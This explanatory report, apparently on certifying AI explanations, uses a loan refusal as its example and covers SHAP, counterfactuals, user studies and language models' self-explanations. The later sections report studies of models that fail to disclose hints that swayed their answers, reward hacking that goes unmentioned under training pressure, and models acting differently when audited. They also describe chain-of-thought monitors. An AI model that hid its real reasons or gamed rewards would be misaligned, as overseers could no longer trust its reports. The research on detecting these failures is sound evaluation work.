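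For a decision tree, a program can check such a claim quickly by going through the leaves. For neural networks and forests of many trees, it has to search all possible inputs for an exception, and no known method is fast in every case. The list of reasons can also become long. A proof covers every record the model could receive, so the list may need extra conditions just to exclude impossible ones, such as an 18-year-old with a 30-year career.

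A sufficient reason can mislead as well, since our applicant's high debt is also sufficient and clearing the missed payment won't help her.

One can also prove that an explanation is stable, so that similar applicants would get similar explanations. Günther and colleagues show that this can make SHAP informative. Suppose a lender proves that, for everyone in a certain region, the SHAP values differ from the applicant's by at most 0.1 in total. A person's SHAP values and the model's average score add up to that person's score, so everyone in the region scores within 0.1 of the applicant's 0.9, and the model refuses them all. If the total were 0.5, scores in the region could be as low as 0.4. The explanation would still meet the mathematical definition, but the applicant couldn't tell whether the model accepts people like her.

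### Proving the calculation without showing the model

A lender can use cryptography to prove how it produced an explanation while keeping its model secret. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model that the lender can't later claim came from a different model. With each letter, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model, run on this applicant's data with the declared method, baseline and random seed, produces exactly this decision and this explanation. The proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of that statement.

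Such a proof would stop the lender from making up numbers, using one model for decisions and another for letters, or rerunning a randomized method until it likes the result. It wouldn't stop X-hacking, because the lender can search for a convenient model before it commits. It also wouldn't stop a model from behaving differently when audited, since that behavior is part of the committed model. The proof doesn't fix any weakness in the declared method, so a correctly calculated SHAP value may still be uninformative.

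The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Proving a calculation takes far more work than doing it, and explanation methods run the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 feature subsets and 100 background records for SHAP in their experiments on tabular data, which comes to 50,000 model runs for one explanation.

### A card that states where the advice holds

Explanation Cards are the most practical of these proposals for a refused applicant. The provider checks where an explanation holds and adds the result in plain language. Günther and colleagues made one for a decision tree that they trained on old German loan records, with amounts in Deutsche Marks (DM). It has four parts:

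- **Decision and advice.** The system refused the loan because the applicant has no savings. She should open a savings account and save 100 DM.
- **Where the advice holds.** It remains valid as long as she has more than 100 DM in savings and doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- **A warning.** Changes in other facts, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her, may alter the decision.
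- **Similar applicants.** People under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

The tree's structure makes the calculation easy because every question on the route to a leaf sets a limit on one feature, so each leaf corresponds to a box of possible applicants. Suppose the 32-year-old whose bank advises her to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000 would then reach a leaf that accepts everyone under 40 with more than $13,000. The advice holds until she turns 40, so she can take two years to save. To find out who else can use it, the bank shifts the box down by the $10,000 she has to add. Anyone under 40 whose balance is now between $3,000 and $13,000, and whom the model refuses for the same reason, can add $10,000 and get the loan.

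These boxes make the counterfactual informative. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative for continuous models if it comes with a region, however small, in which it holds. A promise that more savings never hurt isn't enough by itself, because it covers only people who match the counterfactual exactly in everything else.

A 26-year-old who needs a year to save still can't tell from the German card whether its advice will hold when she is 27, which is the kind of question the cards are meant to answer. The card gives an age limit only in the part about similar applicants, and its warning about other facts ends in "etc." It also describes only one version of the model, so the lender would have to honor old cards after retraining or put an expiry date on them.

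Cards for SHAP are less conclusive. Günther and colleagues designed one for doctors who use a model that predicts heart disease. In one example, the SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients, but the patient's predicted risk fell when the researchers increased only the age. To discourage doctors from reading SHAP values as the effect of age, the card includes a band that shows how much the prediction changes when age varies for each of the patient's 50 nearest neighbors. A wide band means the values should not be read that way. Unlike the box from a decision tree, the band is based on a sample, so a 51st patient could fall outside it.

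Providers must do extra analysis to produce the cards, and each explanation method and use needs its own card design. A card may also show that the region is too small to be useful, which is awkward for the lender but valuable to the applicant. Günther and colleagues have yet to test whether the cards reduce misreadings.

### Which claims an assessor can establish

The table lists statements that a lender could put in a letter and an assessor could check with existing methods.

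| Claim in the letter | Models | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| "With this change, the model would have accepted you" | Any | One run on the altered record |
| "No smaller change would have worked" | Decision trees, or models with few possible inputs | The full model, or a run for every smaller change |
| "The model refuses everyone with these facts" | Decision trees, and other models if the search finishes | The full model |
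| "The advice holds within these limits" | Decision trees | The full model |
| "The advice holds for at least 99% of people within these limits" | Any, with 95% confidence | 299 successful runs on realistic records |
| "We calculated this explanation by the declared method" | Any that the assessor can rerun, or that is small enough for a cryptographic proof | The model, reference data and random seed, or a commitment and a proof |

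The table does not include "Your missed payment mattered most" because that claim has no agreed meaning until somebody specifies a method and a baseline. The assessor can then verify that the arithmetic is correct, which is the last claim in the table.

Access to a model is of little use if the lender made its decisions with a different one. To check, the assessor should pick past applications at random from the lender's records and run them again. If 2,995 decisions all match, she can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 came from something else. Her altered records also have to look like real applications, in case the model behaves differently under audit. For example, she might swap one applicant's postcode for another plausible one and leave the rest of the file unchanged.

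## Whether people understand and benefit from explanations

An assessor with full access to a model can check every claim in a refusal letter without finding out whether applicants understand the letter or get anything out of it. Comprehensibility and usefulness depend on what readers do with an explanation, so only tests with people can establish them. Researchers use four main kinds:

- A rating scale asks people what they think of an explanation. Hoffman and colleagues presented a widely used one, the explanation satisfaction scale, in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). It measures how far users feel that they understand a system.
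- A simulation test asks people to predict the model's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where people predict the output from a case and its explanation, from counterfactual simulation, where they also see the original output and predict what happens after a change. An explanation can give the answer away, for instance if its attributions add up to a refusal, so *ConSim* (2025) withholds explanations from the cases that people have to predict.
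- Comprehension questions check whether people know what follows from an explanation and what doesn't.
- A task test measures how well people do the real job with the explanation and without it, such as how often a loan officer makes the right decision.

Most research on explainability includes no tests with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase such as "user evaluation", and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, tested anything with people. The true share is probably higher, because the search phrases did not include "user study", a common name for such a test. They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had involved users.

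Many of the tests were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether they found the output explainable. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) measured comprehensibility by asking 12 people whether two explanations made sense. Three quarters answered with a plain yes for each explanation, but that doesn't show whether they understood it correctly.

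### Feeling informed and being informed

People can read an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit-card limit. All nine could tell from the SHAP values which features had contributed most. But four also thought that a feature's SHAP value showed what would happen if the feature changed. Our applicant would make this mistake if she expected to gain 0.3 by clearing her missed payment. Counterfactuals misled seven of the nine, who assumed that the features in the suggested change were the most important ones.

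The researchers then tested 316 people online. Each of the ten questions offered the answer "cannot tell from this explanation", which was correct for six. Some participants saw only SHAP values and a brief note about them. Others first practised with a chatbot that told them when SHAP could not answer a question, or with one that also gave them a different explanation that could. Nobody had a chatbot during the test.

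| Preparation | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values and a note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that pointed out the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also gave another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the SHAP explanation. People whose chatbot only pointed out the explanation's limits understood it better than people with no chatbot, but gave it lower ratings for sufficient detail. A lender that went by the ratings would have scrapped the more effective version. However, the chatbot groups spent longer on the study, so some of their gain may have come from practice.

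An earlier study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023), suggests that explanations that are easy to understand can also mislead. It tested four types of explanation on 200 people. Participants understood feature importance and pictures of the model's decision boundary best, but they also inferred the most unsupported information from these two types. People who made such inferences were more confident than those who recognised the explanations' limits.

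Adding more rating questions doesn't solve the problem, because the answers tend to be correlated. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), explanations with high satisfaction ratings also tended to get high ratings for feasibility, completeness and trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that text written by a language model raised people's perceived understanding of explanatory charts and their trust in the AI. Perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the gain in trust (0.239 out of 0.255). If perceived understanding produces trust, an explanation that makes people feel they understand when they don't can lead them to trust incorrect outputs.

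### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

Even when people understand an explanation, it may not help them do their job. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments. The model used either two features or eight, and only some people could see its formula.

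In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people given an eight-feature model without a formula, even though following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it far overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted them from how unusual the apartment was. In the fourth experiment, the researchers added a note that pointed out unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared.

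A loan officer might perfectly predict a model's outputs in a simulation test and still approve its worst mistakes. A certificate based on such a test should cover only people's ability to predict the model.

### Why persuasive explanations can make errors harder to catch

Several studies had reported that explanations made people working with an AI more accurate, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies would have been even more accurate alone. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

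On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw its recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words supporting the recommendation were right 88%, which was not a significant difference. The other two tasks gave similar results. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help.

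Explanations can have this effect because they usually present evidence for only one answer. Highlighting the positive words in a review, for example, makes a positive verdict look well founded and leaves the reader to find the negative words. When Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for both answers in a pilot study, people relied less on wrong recommendations but also benefited less from right ones.

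An explanation can raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching a model's errors. Suppose a lender's model recommends the right decision in 80% of cases, and loan officers accept 85% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. They make the right decision in 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 76% of cases. The lender then adds a persuasive explanation that gives no indication of which recommendations are wrong, and officers accept 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82%, but the share of the model's errors they catch falls from 40% to 30%.

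This explanation would pass a usefulness test based on accuracy alone. The assessor should therefore report separately how often people accept correct recommendations and how often they catch wrong ones. The second figure matters most if the lender employs loan officers to catch errors.

### What newer studies add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared performance using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result.

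Most of those experiments predate modern language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same: people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation.

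That finding is encouraging but weak. It compares different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers call it exploratory. They report it only for the comparison with people working alone. When the AI performs better than people do, simply persuading people to follow it would also produce a gain in that comparison, as it did for the loan officers.

An experiment by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, is consistent with the idea that explanations persuade people. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, and three quarters of them also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People's accuracy did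 not differ significantly between the groups. They followed the model's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase in reliance across the explanation groups came from people following wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further, possibly because people found it unconvincing.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for explanations, but on only one of its two tasks. In a study of visual puzzles, 27 people gave an answer before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

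People answering LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time scored 48.5% if they saw only its answer and 72.5% if they also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5. Those given explanations accepted more of the right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%), which could not have happened if the explanations had only persuaded people to agree with the AI.

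Each group had only 20 people, so the result needs repeating. It may also depend on the task. Someone checking an argument about an LSAT question has everything they need on the page, but a loan officer has nothing comparable to check a predicted default against. The newer studies show that explanations by language models can help people catch errors, but a lender would have to show that its own explanations do.

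### A comprehension test for the refusal letter

An assessor can adapt the "cannot tell" method for the toy lender. The right answers depend on whether the applicant's letter lists the attributions (0.3 for the missed payment, 0.3 for high debt and 0.2 for the short credit history) or gives the counterfactual and an assurance that no smaller change would have worked.

| Question | Letter with attributions | Letter with counterfactual |
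|---|---|---|
| Which facts got the largest share of the score? | Missed payment and high debt | Cannot tell |
| Would the lender have accepted her without the missed payment? | Cannot tell | No |
| Would it have accepted her with neither the missed payment nor the high debt? | Cannot tell | Yes |
| Would it accept someone whose only problem is high debt? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

Readers should again have to get all four right, since anyone who always answers "cannot tell" gets three out of four for the first letter. A lender could also exploit the test by sending a letter that says only "The model refused your application". The right answer to every question would then be "cannot tell", and careful readers would get full marks. The scheme therefore has to specify which questions a letter must enable people to answer. If applicants need to know what would have reversed the decision,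 the letter with the attributions fails without needing to be tested on readers.

Suppose the requirement is that at least 80% of applicants can answer all four questions. By the same calculation as in the reactor test, if 14 randomly chosen applicants all answer correctly, this shows with 95% confidence that at least 80% of such applicants understand the letter (0.8^14 = 0.044). Thirteen would not be enough, because 0.8^13 is 0.055, which is above 0.05.

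The calculation counts each person once, because someone who misreads the letter will probably get several answers wrong. Fourteen people who answer four questions each therefore do not provide 56 independent results. Each person should also read a different letter, drawn at random from the lender's refusals, because a test in which all 14 read the same letter shows only that this letter is clear.

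With so few readers, good letters often fail the test. If 95% of applicants understand the lender's letters, the chance that all 14 readers will understand them is only 49%. If the assessor allows one failure, she needs 22 readers, and the chance of passing rises to 70%. With 100 readers, at least 87 must understand the letters, and letters that 95% of applicants understand are almost certain to pass.

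The larger test need not be expensive. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi paid their online participants $6.10 each for about 15 minutes, so 100 readers would cost $610 in payments, though recruiting people whom a lender has refused would cost more. An assessor could also ask a language model to answer the questions, much as *ConSim* uses one to predict a model's outputs. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such simulators can bypass the explanation, and their answers wouldn't show what applicants understand.

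The lender must not be able to pass just by repeating the test. Letters that only 80% of applicants understand have a 4.4% chance of passing the 14-person test on a single attempt, but a 36% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The assessor should record every attempt and require changes to the letters before each retest.

### A second audience, a second task and a new model

If loan officers also read the explanations, the lender needs a second test with 14 loan officers. Splitting the original 14 places would leave seven people from each audience, and seven successes out of seven show with 95% confidence only that at least about 65% of an audience understands.

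A second task has the same effect. Applicants who know what would have reversed the decision may still be unable to tell whether the lender used someone else's debt by mistake. The assessor could give both tasks to the same people, but they might learn something about the second from the first, so separate groups are safer. Two audiences and two tasks then require four groups of 14, or 56 people. If 95% of people in each audience succeed at each task, the chance that all four groups pass is only about 6%, so the lender would want larger groups.

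Testing usefulness takes many more people because it requires comparing a group that gets the explanation with a group that doesn't. Suppose 60% of applicants can find an error in their file without the explanation and 70% can with it. An assessor needs about 350 people in each group, or 700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

After a model update, the assessor may not have to repeat every test. If the letters keep the same format and length, she can check by computer that their claims are true of the new model and reuse the earlier results on how people read them. If explaining the new model takes eight facts instead of two, she should test people again. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were much worse at predicting a model's output from an eight-feature formula than from a two-feature one. The certificate could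 list the changes that require a new test, such as more facts per letter, different wording or a new group of customers.

### Whether human results vary too much

One objection to certifying explanation quality is that results from human tests are too inconsistent. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey which found that user studies often have conflicting results on how explanations affect trust, understanding and performance. In the 2024 analysis of humans working with AI, 97.7% of the variation in how the combination compared with the better of the two alone came from differences between the studies rather than chance.

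Usability specialists face the same difficulty and deal with it by stating the users, tasks and conditions for each test. The 2024 analysis pooled experiments with different participants, tasks and AI systems. The type of task and data accounted for some of the variation in results, but much of it remains unexplained. Because the experiments differed so much, this variation doesn't show that repeating a fixed test of one letter on one audience would give a different result. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes tests of what people understand as more comparable across studies than self-reported satisfaction.

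Some of the inconsistency comes from small samples. If two laboratories each test 14 people on letters that 95% of applicants understand, they will reach opposite verdicts about half the time. With 100 people each, they will almost always agree. If the true figure is 90%, which is closer to the requirement, they will disagree about 22% of the time even with 100 people each. The certificate could, however, report the measured share as well as the verdict.

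The test procedure is harder to control. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated their first experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, the results were nearly the same. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its formula corrected its mistakes better than people who saw the formula in the first two experiments. A detailed protocol would let two laboratories repeat each other's work, but the result would apply only to workplaces that follow the same procedure.

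The assessor can reproduce fairly well the conditions in which an applicant reads a letter at home. To test explanations with loan officers, she would have to reproduce the lender's working routine, including whether officers form their own view before they see the recommendation. If the lender later reversed that order, it would need a new test of usefulness even though the model and its explanations had not changed.

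## Explanations that language models give of themselves

SHAP and similar methods run a model many times and calculate an explanation from the results. A language model can also generate explanations of its own decisions. For example, a lender could give a language model an applicant's file, ask it to accept or refuse the application, and print its reasons in the decision letter. These reasons are easy to read, and the model can answer follow-up questions about them. But an assessor cannot check them by repeating a calculation, because no declared method produced them. The model generates them as it generates any other text, and they can be fluent even when they are false.

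If the toy lender's formula made the decision and a language model only wrote the letter, an assessor could check the letter against the formula. Checking the letter is harder when the language model also makes the decision.

### Reasoning before the answer, justification after it

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. It becomes part of the input from which the model computes the answer, so it can affect the result. An assessor can test whether it does by editing the chain. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Lanham and colleagues shortened some chains and added mistakes to others, the effect on the answers varied a lot from task to task. Even a chain that affects the answer may omit factors that matter, because nothing forces the model to write them all down.

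A justification that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. At best, it is an accurate account of how the model reached it. Refusal letters normally give this kind of justification, and the applicant may never see the reasoning that came before the answer.

### Planting a hint

In the most common test, the assessor gives the model a known reason to choose an answer and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought didn't mention the cause. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six types of hint in 2025. According to Young's account of their results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%.

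Young applied the test to 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of these cases in which it does.

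For a lender, the hint could be a note in the file that the branch manager expects a refusal.

The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and disclosed the hint in 69.7% of them. Individual models' disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size made little difference. The type of hint mattered more. Models disclosed 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

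Young measured a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his criterion for disclosure was broader, and the provider may have updated the model between the two studies. A certifier would need to rule out all three explanations before comparing results from two laboratories.

Changing only the criterion used to judge an explanation can reverse the verdict. Young had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. He also tried a two-stage method that first searched for telltale phrases and then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

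| Model | Disclosure rate, single judge | Disclosure rate, two-stage method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. With a pass mark of 80%, six of the 12 would pass by one method and fail by the other. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports an overall rate of 74.4% on the same cases using a third method, which only searches for phrases. The results differ partly because the methods count different things as disclosure. A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then gives an invented, unrelated argument passes a phrase search, but arguably it shouldn't pass a faithfulness test.

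An assessor who reads a model's full reasoning can also find influences that are missing from its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the reasoning with the answer given to the user in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In more than half, the answer contained no acknowledgement of the hint, and in 11.8% there was none in the reasoning either. An applicant who receives only the answer would therefore miss many of these influences.

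*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests the link between a model's reasoning and its later account. The experimenters insert an instruction into the reasoning to leave out an obvious answer, such as Einstein, along with a reason for doing so. They then check whether the model's later account discloses that reason. In the lender's case, the file could contain candid reasoning while the letter gave a different explanation.

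Hint tests are getting less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores every hint produces no cases to score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues expect this to happen more often (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026). They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Even a perfect disclosure rate would only cover reasons that the assessor planted, while the applicant wants to know about the reasons that were already there.

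### Changing what the explanation mentions

The assessor can test the letter's explanation without a hint by changing the factor presented as decisive and running the model again, as with feature attributions. She should also change factors that the letter leaves out. If changing one of those flips the decision, the letter omitted something important.

Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on and cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When they swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The four men died both times, and the principle it cited could not account for this. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

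*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) mentions an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that tests like these measure only whether a model is consistent with its explanation. The model could be consistent for reasons unrelated to the explanation. This objection is fair for anyone who wants to know what happens inside the model, but it matters less for the applicant. If the letter says that clearing two debts would get her the loan, and this is true, she can rely on the letter however the model arrived at it.

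### Predicting other decisions

Mayne and colleagues turn this idea into a score. They measure faithfulness with a counterfactual simulation test, like those used on people, and run it both with and without the explanation:

1. The model decides a case and explains its decision.
2. A predictor, in their study another language model, sees the case and the decision and predicts the first model's decision on a similar case.
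3. The predictor tries again with the explanation.
4. The first model decides the similar case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27%. Subtracting the accuracy without the explanation matters because a predictor can often guess from general knowledge that a model will refuse people with large debts. The similar cases came from real datasets and differed from the original in at most two features, so they avoid most of the strange inputs that cause problems in tests of feature attributions.

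Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases on topics such as income, heart disease and moral dilemmas. On average, every model's explanations helped predict its decisions, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Some of the shortfall arises because models decide inconsistently. Qwen3-32B's decisions varied so much between runs that even a perfect predictor could have reached only 77.8%.

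They read the gains as a positive case for faithfulness, partly because a model's own explanations helped more than those of a different model that had given the same answer. But the difference was small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, so a model with no access to how the decision was made could provide nearly nine tenths of the benefit. Much of what these explanations convey seems to be a sensible account of the case, which any capable model could write.

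The average also hides harmful explanations. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%, and the sample was large enough to place it between 7.0% and 8.5%. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. As with feature attributions, the failure rate looks like a better basis for a pass mark than an average, but nobody has yet worked out what rate would be tolerable.

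*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar comparison with people as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues also consider its results positive. A lender's assessor would probably use models for most cases and people for a sample.

### Faithful, or good enough to monitor

Supervisors often read a model's reasoning to catch the model doing something it shouldn't, which is a narrower aim than understanding the reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, based on its actions, outputs and other evidence.

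A chain of thought can be monitorable without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose a lender's model uses postcodes despite being forbidden to. One chain of thought might give a muddled account of the decision but mention the postcode, which is all the supervisor needs. Another might be accurate on every point it covers but leave out the postcode. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer), and treats faithfulness separately.

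OpenAI's measure in *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor flags by the share of good cases that it does not flag. Suppose an assessor prepares 100 files in which changing the postcode demonstrably changes the decision, and 100 in which it doesn't. If a monitor that reads the reasoning flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test sets and the scoring code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so outsiders can use them. A certifier would need new cases, because developers can also use the released ones to prepare for the test.

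Monitorability looks like the better candidate for a requirement. The assessor decides what the monitor has to detect and knows the right answer in each case, whereas nobody can observe a model's "true" reasoning to check a chain of thought against it. The two error rates also relate directly to harm. But the score depends on both the model and the monitor. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, and a weaker one might do worse on the same text. A certificate would therefore have to name the monitor and the kinds of misconduct it covers. It would be useful to supervisors but would not help the applicant understand her letter, for which the prediction test is more suitable.

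Training is the main threat to both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warned that rewarding reasoning for how it looks may make it a poorer guide to how the model decides. Google DeepMind has since published some evidence of this in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a small experimental run where training put pressure on the reasoning text, the share of reward hacks (solutions that score well without doing the task properly) that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure. A certificate that encouraged developers to train on the certified text could therefore make the text less informative.

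Developers also seem able to train models to be easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor's verdicts. It improved monitorability in all three models that they had first made harder to monitor. Engineers could therefore work towards meeting a requirement of this kind.

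Outside assessors have trouble getting the evidence they need. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that in May 2026 OpenAI's interface gave customers only summaries of the reasoning, while some of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) want developers to report five indicators, including faithfulness. They put access for qualified third parties first because outsiders can't check the other four indicators without it. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each left out at least one indicator, although every indicator had appeared in at least one developer's reports. They don't prescribe how to measure the indicators, so that developers can adopt better methods and the measurements are harder to game. That flexibility suits disclosure better than certification, which needs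 a fixed test.

### Whether every group gets equally good explanations

A lender might treat two groups alike in its decisions and still give one of them worse explanations. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested for this with 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a demographic signal, such as the person's name. The prompt stated the decision and asked each of five models to explain it. Software then compared the 400 pairs of explanations on eight measures, including length, number of separate reasons, tone, hedging and reading level.

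All eight showed highly significant differences, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Veldanda tested whether the size of each difference, ignoring its direction, was above zero, which is true of any two texts that aren't identical. The study also had no pairs of names from the same group, which would have shown how much explanations vary when the group doesn't change.

The results that show the direction of each difference are more informative and much more modest. None of the five measures reported this way differed significantly between racial minorities and white people, or between older and younger people. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer on average than those for men and contained 1.25 more reasons. Explanations for Muslims contained 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians, but only eight scenarios dealt with religion. Four of the 25 comparisons were significant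 at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance.

The property itself is a good candidate for certification once the test has a proper control. An assessor could swap the names on real applications, both within groups and between them, and see whether swaps between groups change the letters more. She should also measure something closer to quality than length, such as whether each letter is right about what would have reversed the decision, which she could check by rerunning the model. With 1,000 letters per group, of which 95% are right, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about two percentage points. Software can do all of this, and the target is easier to justify than most pass marks in this field because the obvious aim is no difference.

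However, letters can be equal in quality and still all be poor. Veldanda told two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every case with equal care, and both instructions cut one disparity by 78–95%. This disparity is in how much an explanation changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision, and it would also shrink if every explanation became equally generic. A requirement for equality therefore only makes sense alongside a minimum standard for everyone.

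### When the model changes or recognises the test

Because a certificate covers only one version of a product, updates can leave a lender without a valid one. If the lender's supplier releases a new model every four months and an assessment takes two months, the lender will have a certificate for the model in use only half the time, even if each assessment starts on release day. Results from the old version are a poor guide to the new one. Within one model family in Young's study, the disclosure rate was 56.3% for QwQ-32B and 68.3% for the later Qwen3.5-27B, and the rate could just as well fall with the next version.

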